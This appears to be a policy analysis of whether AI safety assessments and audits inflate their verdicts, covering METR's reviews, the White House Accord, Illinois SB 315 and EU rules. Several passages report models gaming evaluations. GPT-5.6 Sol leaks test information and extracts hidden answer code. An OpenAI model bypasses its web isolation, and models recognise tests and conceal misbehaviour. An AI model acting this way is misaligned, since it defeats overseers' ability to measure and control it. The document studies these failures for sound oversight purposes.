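METR has published assessments for long enough to allow a rough comparison over time. It has said that its 2023 work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots that should not be called audits. In 2024 it evaluated GPT-4o, o1-preview and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in partnership with their developers. Its later reports have increasingly addressed the developer's whole argument about a risk as well as the model's capabilities.

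| Date and subject | Access | Conclusion | Main caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | Tests before release, under a confidentiality agreement | Could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes | OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report |
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted risk report and other private material | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | Several supporting claims weak, tests possibly unreliable |
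| May 2026, automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk report and other private material | Agreed that the risk was very low | Anthropic's evidence did not establish it |
| June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol | Several versions of the model, its raw reasoning, and information from OpenAI | Below the Critical threshold | No robust measurement of its abilities |
| September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days and information from Anthropic | Consistent with Anthropic's view, by Anthropic's account | Preliminary |
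| November 2026, automated research at Anthropic | Over eleven weeks, interviews and extensive private data | Agreed that the risk was low, but a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The figure for GPT-5 comes from Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, a summary of METR's report.

These verdicts do not look like grade inflation. The later ones are no more favourable than the earlier ones, and METR attached serious criticisms to several of them. But the series does not rule inflation out, because the models, the risks and METR's access all changed between reports.

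METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in its March, May and November reviews. Because the verdict was the same each time, readers can learn how the reviews differed only from what METR wrote around it.

Repeated agreement could mean that Anthropic's judgements were right. It could also mean that reading the conclusion in advance swayed METR, much as a hint swayed the accountable raters in Mero and Motowidlo's experiment. METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving is better evidence of independent judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, yet they reported one.

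The developer's own verdicts also became less favourable. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An evaluator who agreed with Anthropic before and after such a change would seem equally approving each time, even though the assessment they agreed with had become less favourable.

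METR's conclusion about the November threshold was milder than that of its employee Ajeya Cotra. METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning line, while Cotra wrote that a threshold of "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already, as Mowshowitz reports. The difference alone does not establish leniency, because an organization may choose more cautious words than one employee when its researchers disagree.

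### Verdicts that came after the release

METR published its review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, weeks after the model went on sale. METR (2026) acknowledged that it would have been less confident without those uneventful weeks. Its May review also relied on later evidence.

An evaluator giving a verdict on launch day would not have had this evidence. An honest report from METR at that point would probably have been less favourable. A verdict can therefore become more favourable between draft and publication because new evidence has arrived. A historian comparing early and late verdicts on the same model would have to separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of pressure by the developer.

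Developers can also improve their argument after reading the criticism. Anthropic revised both of its reports on Opus 4.6, and METR wrote a second review of each. METR published both versions of its reviews, explained the differences and told readers to prefer the original. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version of the May review, still found Anthropic's support for its conclusion inadequate.

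Without the first version, readers would see a polished argument and a review of it but would not know how weak the original had been. Publishing both versions records what the evaluator thought before the developer responded. Recommendation letters rarely leave such a record, because a writer who softens a draft sends only the final version.

METR has also acknowledged that its review practices would not hold up against a developer who tried to game them. Its first review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, 2025) relied on drafts and other materials that Anthropic chose to share. A reviewer can find a gap in an argument by reading it closely, but may need to inspect the company's systems to find a fact the company left out.

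### When METR would not vouch for a number

METR usually summarises a model's abilities as a time horizon. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, or for which it has estimated how long people would need. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete in half of its attempts.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on these tasks that METR could not settle on a figure. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

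| Model and treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

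The figures for Opus 4.6 are from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Each way of scoring cheating measures something slightly different. Counting it as failure follows METR's normal rules, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which made the interval so wide.

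METR published all three estimates and told readers that none was a robust measurement. A more accommodating evaluator could have reported only the 11.3-hour estimate, which followed its standard method. R&D World notes that OpenAI's system card also acknowledged cheating and fabricated research results, so the company did not hide this finding.

METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that its abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's conclusion depended more on the developer's evidence once its own test had failed.

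The British institute goes further and does not certify models at all, because it considers the science too young for independent evaluators to confidently assure others that a system is safe. This protects readers from one kind of inflated attestation, as long as developers do not present the institute's tests as a certificate.

### Narrow scope

A strict evaluator's report can still tell readers little, for example if the evaluator examined only a small part of the problem. METR concentrated on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do and gave less attention to how it tended to behave. At the time, METR considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, which Jurkovic and colleagues called "relatively lightweight", relied only on the company's internal report.

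Neither choice is lenient if the evaluator states it clearly. An inspector who finds a building's wiring sound has not approved its roof. The finding becomes misleading when a developer or journalist shortens "we found no problem in the part we examined" to "independent experts found no problem".

Outside evaluators can report much less favourable findings about the same company when it lets them look for faults instead of asking for their opinion on a finished argument. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, also found new vulnerabilities.

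Narrowing the scope of an evaluation can also make reports more favourable over time. For example, an evaluator might examine five risks one year and find a serious problem in one, then examine only the other four the next year and find none. The second report would be more favourable even if neither the model nor the evaluator's standards had changed. A fair comparison over time would have to cover the same risks, tested with similar access.

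### Tests that models have outgrown

Models can also become too good for a test. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that the leading models had nearly reached the top of METR's set of software tasks. Few tasks could still separate strong models, and METR had often estimated, rather than measured, how long the longest ones took people. As a result, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

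If only five tasks challenge the best models, one extra success raises the score on those tasks by 20 percentage points, so luck can easily decide which model looks better. The scores are compressed, as they are when every student in a class gets an A, but the cause here is a test that is too easy rather than a lenient evaluator.

By November, METR was warning that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. It gave this warning alongside its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that take people much longer, and others with no single right answer. Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found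 none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These tasks leave room for higher scores again, but they also bring back a human rater. A computer can check whether a program passes a test, while a person has to decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful. That person may be lenient, strict or inconsistent, so the methods researchers use to study appraisals and letters would become relevant to scoring AI models too.

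Automatic scoring has its own bias. In March 2026 METR reported that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing code that recent AI agents wrote for a popular benchmark. An evaluator who accurately reported the pass rate could therefore lead readers to overrate the agents' work. In a safety assessment, this error might make a model look either safer or more dangerous, though overestimating a model's ability usually makes it look more dangerous.

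### Models that recognise a test

The third problem is specific to AI. Unlike a factory's chimney, an AI model might behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. Opus 4 and o3 sometimes noticed this in the labs' exchange.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over Opus 4.6 in March concerned tests of the model's alignment, which Anthropic had partly relied on. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It had also seen some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate both this awareness and reasoning that hides a model's intentions.

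Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model often recognised when it was being evaluated and did not always say so. An evaluator who searches a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this may be a test" will therefore miss some of these cases.

In November 2026 METR published work by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models could increasingly distinguish the two kinds. Models often detected that their surroundings looked fake or that the task was a trap to induce misbehaviour. A model that recognises a test has the opportunity to change its behaviour, though recognition alone does not prove that it does.

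If a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, evaluators will see none of that misbehaviour in the tests it recognises.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour the evaluator sees | Chance of seeing none in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 2% | 13% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 61% |

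If successive models became better at recognising tests, an honest evaluator using the same method would report less and less misbehaviour even if the models' real behaviour had not improved. The reports would inflate even though the evaluator's standards and incentives stayed the same, so changing the source of funding or limiting favourable verdicts would not correct the problem.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR about incidents it had detected internally. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches such faults would probably catch more dangerous ones too. METR also warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

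That reasoning is sensible, but it makes a report that finds no faults hard to interpret. The model could be safer, or it could be better at hiding its faults. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle the question, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

These three problems make it harder to measure inflation from the wording of reports. Favourable phrases would become more common if evaluators became more lenient, but also if they examined fewer risks or if models recognised more tests. To detect leniency, researchers would have to give the same evidence to independent readers and ask whether it supports the published verdict. Outsiders cannot do this when most of the evidence is redacted, as it was in November.

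### The charge that evaluators accept the labs' framing

Some critics in the AI safety community consider evaluators too accommodating even when their individual findings are accurate. They argue that evaluators, who often share social circles with lab employees, treat developers as well-meaning colleagues when they should press them harder. They also object when developers set the scope of an assessment or have the right to approve its publication. On this view, an evaluator who carefully answers the developer's question helps make the developer look responsible, whatever the answer is.

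Apollo Research anticipated part of this criticism in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). The group listed false confidence and "safety washing" (using an audit to look safer than one is) among the risks of its own work, and warned that developers might tailor their models to pass audits. It defended outside auditing by arguing that outside auditors have fewer conflicts of interest than a lab's own staff, who may not want to slow down their colleagues, and that even an imperfect audit can catch some flaws. It acknowledged that outside auditors have perverse incentives too, and thought that their recommendations would need a regulator's backing.

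METR told readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked some conclusions. METR still called the evaluation an excellent step forward, arguing that informal arrangements let evaluators and developers try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

METR's record is fairly good evidence against the charge of simple flattery. It has publicly rejected a developer's evidence, refused to vouch for its own measurement and disclosed that a company removed most of its best evidence. The complaint about framing is harder to dismiss, because a warning in a footnote helps only those who read it and METR cannot control how a company summarises its work. Critics want evaluators to refuse any assignment whose scope the developer sets without telling the public. That would make the reports easier to interpret, but there might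 be fewer of them if developers responded by withdrawing access.

### The dispute over publishing American government tests

A government institute depends less on a developer's goodwill, but it has political superiors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, evaluates models before release under voluntary agreements with AI companies. According to *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026), news emerged in June 2026 that the administration had asked CAISI to "stop issuing public reports of its model assessments".

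Merve Hickok heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organization, and the article is an opinion piece. It describes the request as censorship and links it to a 2 June executive order that set up a separate, voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities. Officials will classify the benchmarks for that review, and the director of the National Security Agency will decide which models meet the threshold.

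Hickok accepts that secrecy has a purpose, since a published benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. But participating companies will presumably learn how their own models scored, while the public, outside researchers and many defenders of important computer networks will not. Hickok would have preferred a public evaluation standard.

Secret assessments cannot give the public an inflated picture, because the public never sees them. They may also be more candid, as employers' private ratings of freelancers were. But if partial secrecy let a company disclose good results and withhold bad ones, the public would see only the good ones, however strict the government's testers were.

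## Auditors hired by AI companies under the White House Accord and state laws

METR and government institutes usually test AI models by invitation and without charging the developer. Six American companies have now agreed to hire auditors as well, and Illinois will soon require the largest developers to do so. A fee can pay for thorough work, but auditors may also soften their findings to avoid losing a client. When industrial plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, the auditors hid most of the plants' violations.

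### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control for companies with the most advanced models.

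In the first layer, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keeps them from breaking into computer systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

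The auditor therefore has to check whether the company's controls work, which is a narrower question than whether its models are safe. A company could operate every control perfectly and still release a dangerous model if none of the controls covered the danger. The White House described the job more broadly in December, when it announced that the companies would hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A reader who remembers that phrase may mistake a favourable report on a few controls for one on the models.

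Checking that a control exists is also much easier than checking that it works. SiliconANGLE's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that leading labs already have many of the controls in the accord. OpenAI had a mechanism to isolate a model from the web, but the model bypassed it and was behind a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An auditor who only read about the mechanism would have concluded that it was in place.

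Accountants make a similar distinction in SOC 2 examinations, common audits of how American companies protect data. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accord calls for the more demanding kind of check, but it lets the auditor decide how hard to try to defeat a control.

The Accord's text is only one page long, so it leaves much else open. Each company chooses its own auditor, which reports to the board committee. None of the four layers provides for publication, so customers may learn only that an audit took place or read the company's own summary of it.

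The accord is also voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to Infosecurity Magazine it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories left open turning its steps into law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Axios, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

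### Hiring the auditor before writing the standard

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Stan 2026, *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*). By the end of the year, each company will form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting.

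A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled what the auditor will check. Hiring early lets the auditor start learning about the company and perhaps notice gaps in a draft standard. But an auditor who helps write the standard has a reason to find later that it works well.

The larger difficulty is that each company can set these standards for itself. Suppose one company promises that its monitoring will catch 95% of a model's attempts to break out of a test, and it catches 90%. Another promises 50% and catches 60%. Honest auditors would fail the first company and pass the second, although the first company's monitoring is much better. Ratings could also inflate over time if companies lowered their promises, even if every auditor stayed as strict as before.

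Common standards would reduce this problem, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop them. They could build on a framework for AI safety audits that, according to SiliconANGLE, the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. Companies' advice is useful because they know which controls are practical, but they also have an interest in a standard they can easily pass.

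### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a critical gap because it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, while the other might agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

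Desai is also concerned that when an auditor finds something serious, the developer may dispute the finding or press the auditor to narrow the scope. If the auditor gives way, the board committee will never learn how large the problem was, and so cannot make sure the company fixes it.

Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business relationships, publish their methods, have their work independently reviewed, and state in their reports what they left out. Desai also thinks an audit needs two kinds of expertise, since people who understand how models behave may know little about auditing a company's procedures, and vice versa.

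In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), another auditor makes the related complaint that careful auditors need protection from being undercut by careless ones. A client who only wants a certificate has little reason to pay for extra weeks of testing. In Gujarat, the usual fee did not even cover the measurements the law required.

Both critics work in the business they want to regulate. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai's article discloses. Strict entry rules could bring such firms more work and shut out research groups that lack accreditation but know more about how models misbehave. This is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedies, but it does not weaken the criticism, because anyone can see that the one-page text lacks the definitions.

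Requiring auditors to be qualified would probably not be enough to prevent inflated attestations. Gujarat's auditors had to be certified, and most of them still reported too little pollution. Disclosing a conflict of interest would not remove it. Under all of Desai's proposals, a developer could still choose its auditor, pay it and hire a different one the following year.

### Illinois and the annual audit

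Congress has not enacted the proposed FRONTIER Act, so the duty to commission an audit in the United States comes from an Illinois law, SB 315. Illinois adopted the law, called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, lawmakers modelled much of it on laws in California and New York, which require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither of those laws requires an independent audit.

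The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million (Cooley, 2026).

Each year the auditor must examine whether the developer has complied with the Act and assess the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. One of the developer's main duties is to publish and follow a safety framework, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as a documented protocol for managing catastrophic risks. The developer writes the framework, so it can make compliance easier by writing an unambitious one, much as under the accord.

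Outsiders can read a developer's framework under the Illinois law. Skadden notes that the developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If a company passed its audit every year while its framework became weaker, a researcher could compare the versions and see that the favourable verdicts meant less than before. Under the accord, outsiders may be unable to make that comparison.

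According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be made public within 30 days. Both documents also go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The ban on financial interests presumably covers holdings such as shares but not audit fees, since the developer has to retain the auditor and will normally pay the fee. An auditor that owns no shares may therefore still depend on the developer for next year's contract.

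The redactions will matter because a verdict on compliance is likely to be uninformative by itself. If 19 audits in 20 found that the developer had complied, a reader could guess nearly all the verdicts in advance (an entropy of 0.29 bits each), even if every verdict were correct. Most of the useful information would be in details such as which controls came close to failing, and developers may have good security reasons for redacting some of these details.

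Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company that barely counts as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. A damaging audit report could cost a developer more in lost customers than in fines, which gives it a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor than to fear the attorney general.

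Companies that signed the accord will also have time to try out auditors, because they should hire one a full year before the Illinois duty begins. If the first auditor proves too demanding, a developer can choose a different firm for the audit whose results it has to publish. It might also keep the first firm because it did good work. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a developer chose its auditor for leniency or for good work.

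Cooley compares the Illinois audits with those under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The European law defines auditor independence much more precisely. Under Article 37, a platform pays for a yearly audit, but the auditor must not have sold it related services in the previous 12 months, may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform still chooses its auditor, but these rules exclude some of the closest relationships.

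### Outside evaluators under the European code

The European Union has a separate code for AI developers, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). It is voluntary, but following it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code's safety chapter calls for independent external evaluators to test the most capable models, in addition to the developer's own tests. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. Unlike the accord, the code therefore sets at least basic qualifications for evaluators.

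The code lets a developer do without outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Its example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. That is four weeks, the entire time between the White House meeting on 3 December and the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. Companies that had not started looking by the time of the meeting would have to hurry or hire someone they already knew.

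Both exceptions are reasonable, but each relies partly on the developer's judgement. A developer that wanted to avoid outside testing could argue that its new model closely resembled the old one, or set terms that no good evaluator would accept. The Commission's AI Office receives the developer's safety report and can question such claims. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, so there is some chance that someone will repeat a European evaluator's work.

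The European evaluators test models, the Illinois auditors will examine compliance with a law, and the accord's auditors will examine a company's controls. One developer could therefore collect three favourable attestations about different things. A customer who counted them as three independent confirmations that a model was safe would give them too much weight.

### Rating the audit as well as the company

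Months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show readers how much they can rely on an audit. The levels describe the depth of the audit, so a company could do well or badly in an audit at any level.

At the first level, the auditor examines particular systems for a limited time and has to trust much of what the developer provides. At the second, the auditor sees more of the company's internal information and also examines how the organization manages risk. Each further level gives the auditor deeper and longer access and relies less on the developer's honesty. A fourth-level audit would run continuously and remain reliable even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The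 upper levels will require methods that auditors do not yet have.

The level of an audit affects how much a clean report should reassure readers. Suppose one in five developers has a serious flaw in its safety practices, and both a shallow and a deep audit would clear 95% of sound developers. The shallow audit would also clear 60% of flawed developers, while the deep audit would clear only 10%. The chance of a serious flaw would then be about 14% after a clean report from the shallow audit and under 3% after one from the deep audit. Both reports could contain exactly the same sentence, so readers would need to know the level of the audit to tell which figure applied.

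The levels would also help researchers measure inflation. METR's access varied so much between its reviews of Anthropic that nobody could tell whether its standards had changed. If every attestation included its level, researchers could compare first-level audits from different years.

But the labels could inflate. An auditor under pressure might call an audit second-level after a few interviews with staff, and competitors would then have to do the same to keep their clients. Partly for this reason, the proposal includes a body to inspect the auditors. It could examine a sample of audits, compare the work done with the level claimed, and publish the results.

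How much this would achieve depends on what the inspectors do. If they only read an auditor's files, they can find missing steps and conclusions that do not follow from the evidence, but they may not notice evidence that is plausible but false, like many of the pollution readings in Gujarat. To catch false evidence, an inspector of AI audits would sometimes have to repeat a test on the developer's systems, which would require the same access the auditor had.

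### Whether the market will improve by itself

Optimists can point to financial auditing, where companies listed on American stock exchanges have hired and paid their own auditors since the 1930s and investors still find the audited accounts useful. AI auditing can also borrow methods that accountants took decades to develop. Desai describes a new service, from AIUC and the American accountants' professional body, that combines a SOC 2 examination with tests of AI agents, which auditors repeat every quarter.

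Developers may also come to want credible audits. Axios reports that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that OpenAI postponed its own listing until it could make confident decisions about safety. Investors who read such a warning have good reason to ask who has checked the company's controls. Developers would gain little from hiring lenient auditors if investors and large customers learned to ignore their reports.

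Pessimists expect developers to shop for an easy auditor, which could happen even if no auditor is lenient on purpose. Suppose that five auditors each approve 90% of sound developers and 20% of flawed ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that a developer can learn from early conversations what each auditor would conclude. A developer with a serious flaw then has a 67% chance of finding at least one who would approve it. If a fifth of developers have such a flaw and all developers shop around, about 14% of approved developers will be flawed, compared with 5% if each had to accept the first auditor it met.

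The effect grows with the number of auditors. A flawed developer has a 36% chance of finding a favourable auditor among two and an 89% chance among ten. Favourable reports would therefore become more common as new firms entered the market, even if no firm lowered its standards. In practice, the effect would be smaller because auditors would make some of the same mistakes and developers could not predict every verdict. But it would add to any deliberate leniency. Credit ratings became less accurate where a third agency gained market share.

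Financial auditing needed legislation to address these problems. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a public board to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also made a committee of independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. American listed companies must also announce a change of auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one, which makes shopping around for an auditor more visible.

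The precedent of financial auditing suggests that audits paid for by clients can become useful, but it is weak evidence that the market will make them useful without legislation. Nearly seventy years passed between the first federal audit requirements and the creation of the inspection board. Financial auditors also work with settled accounting rules, and investors can sue them when a company fails. AI auditors have few such rules, and a flaw they miss may cause no visible harm for years.

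Critics of the accord made a similar point to Rugaber and colleagues. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable, and thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

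One part of the accord, the independent board committee, resembles the reformed system. A small change would let that committee choose the auditor as well as receive the reports. The six companies' published commitments require them to hire an auditor but not to name it, so whether they name their auditors anyway will be an early sign of the market's direction. If they do, outsiders can at least look for other business ties and notice when a company changes firms.

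The table compares the new arrangements with METR's voluntary evaluations and with the system that researchers tested in Gujarat.

| Regime | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who sees the full report? | Does anyone repeat the work? | What does the assessor lose by being wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Developer | Developer | Board committee | No provision for it | Reputation |
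| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer, if the auditor has no financial interest in it | Developer | Developer; the public gets a summary and a redacted version | Partly, in the next yearly audit, perhaps by the same firm | Reputation and perhaps future contracts |
| EU code of practice | Developer, from qualified evaluators | Usually the developer | Developer, and the AI Office within the limits of confidentiality | The Commission may test the model itself | Reputation and perhaps future contracts |
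| METR's voluntary evaluations | Developer usually invites METR | METR's donors | METR and the developer | Rarely | Readers' trust |
| Gujarat's experimental system | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Plant and regulator | Yes, for a random 20% of readings | Up to a third of the highest fee |

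## Which safeguards against inflation would work for AI assessments

The safeguards in the human cases worked under conditions that AI assessment often lacks. The US Army's senior raters assess many officers, companies employ everyone on their calibration panels, and Gujarat's engineers could measure the same chimney again. An AI assessor may review only a few systems a year, works for a separate organization, and studies models that developers soon replace.

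### A cap with only six models

Suppose an assessor reviews six models a year and may pass at most three. If all six are safe, the assessor has to refuse three of them, so half the verdicts are wrong however good the assessor's judgement is. If none is safe, the cap allows the assessor to refuse all six, but one who wants to please developers can still pass three without exceeding it. A forced distribution that required exactly three passes would make even an honest assessor pass three unsafe models.

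The table assumes an assessor who always knows which models are safest and uses all three passes.

| Safe models out of six | Wrong verdicts | Chance if 80% of models are safe | Chance if half are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 safe models refused | 26% | 2% |
| 5 | 2 safe models refused | 39% | 9% |
| 4 | 1 safe model refused | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | None | 8% | 31% |
| 2 | 1 unsafe model passed | 2% | 23% |
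| 1 | 2 unsafe models passed | 0.2% | 9% |
| 0 | 3 unsafe models passed | Under 0.01% | 2% |

Suppose an assessor reviews six models a year and can pass at most three. If 80% of models are safe, the assessor refuses at least one safe model in nine years out of ten. Even if the cap matches the true share of safe models, the assessor makes almost one mistake a year on average, which is 16% of verdicts. With 60 models and 30 passes, only about 5% of verdicts would be wrong, because the share of safe models varies less from year to year in larger groups.

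The assessor could save unused passes for later years, as Army raters can. That would even out chance differences between years, but it wouldn't help if models in general became safer or more dangerous. A wrong refusal could also cost a developer months of revenue, so developers would oppose the cap more strongly than officers oppose theirs. They could also get around it by submitting weak models to absorb the refusals, or by submitting early in the year before the passes ran out. An assessor could also rotate passes among its clients.

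A cap would do less harm if it applied to a distinction above the ordinary pass, such as "exemplary safety practice". A safe model that didn't earn the distinction could still go on sale, and developers would have something scarce to compete for.

### Ranking the claims within one report

An assessor with only one client can still make comparisons, because a developer usually makes several safety claims at once. It might claim that its model cannot help build a biological weapon, that its filters stop misuse, that its monitoring would catch sabotage, that thieves could not copy the model, and that its tests would have revealed a hidden goal. The assessor would have to rank these claims from best to worst supported. As in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example of the two students, the assessor could then praise one claim only by placing another below it.

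There are 120 ways to rank five claims, so a ranking can convey up to 6.9 bits of information, whereas an assessor who calls all five "adequately supported" in every report conveys no information.

But if customers always ask about biological weapons and never about theft, an assessor who wants to please the developer will rank the weapons claim first whatever the evidence. Even the top claim may be poorly supported, so the assessor should also mark the point in the list below which the evidence doesn't establish the claims. METR made this kind of judgement in May about Anthropic's evidence on automated research.

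Nobody appears to have tested such rankings on safety reports, but research on AI models that review scientific papers suggests when a ranking can remain useful even if the reviewer is lenient. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three AI models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, using the same versions that human reviewers had seen. The human reviewers' scores averaged 4.3 out of 10 and GPT-5's averaged 6.8, but GPT-5 tended to give higher scores to the papers that people preferred (a correlation of 0.62). A reader who used only GPT-5's ranking would have avoided its leniency and kept much of the information in its scores.

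The other two models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, both gave an average score of 7.9, and their scores had almost no relation to the human ones. Ranking can remove a steady upward bias, but it doesn't help if the rater hasn't distinguished better work from worse. The experiment also compared papers by different authors, which may be easier than comparing five claims that rest on overlapping evidence.

Ranking would add little work for the assessor, who has to examine each claim anyway. The bigger problem is that attackers could use a published ranking to find the weakest defence, so the bottom of the list might have to go only to a regulator and the company's board. A developer could game the ranking by adding weak claims about unimportant matters. Adding three of these would move its worst serious claim from fifth out of five to fifth out of eight. It could also merge a weak claim with a strong one.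 Both tricks would be harder if a regulator or the assessor wrote the list of claims.

### Who could sit on a panel

A panel can correct individual leniency, as calibration panels in companies do, but only if its members do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three assessors would clear 20% of flawed systems. If their mistakes are independent, a majority of the three would clear about 10%. If all three read the same documents from the developer and are misled in the same way, the majority still clears 20%.

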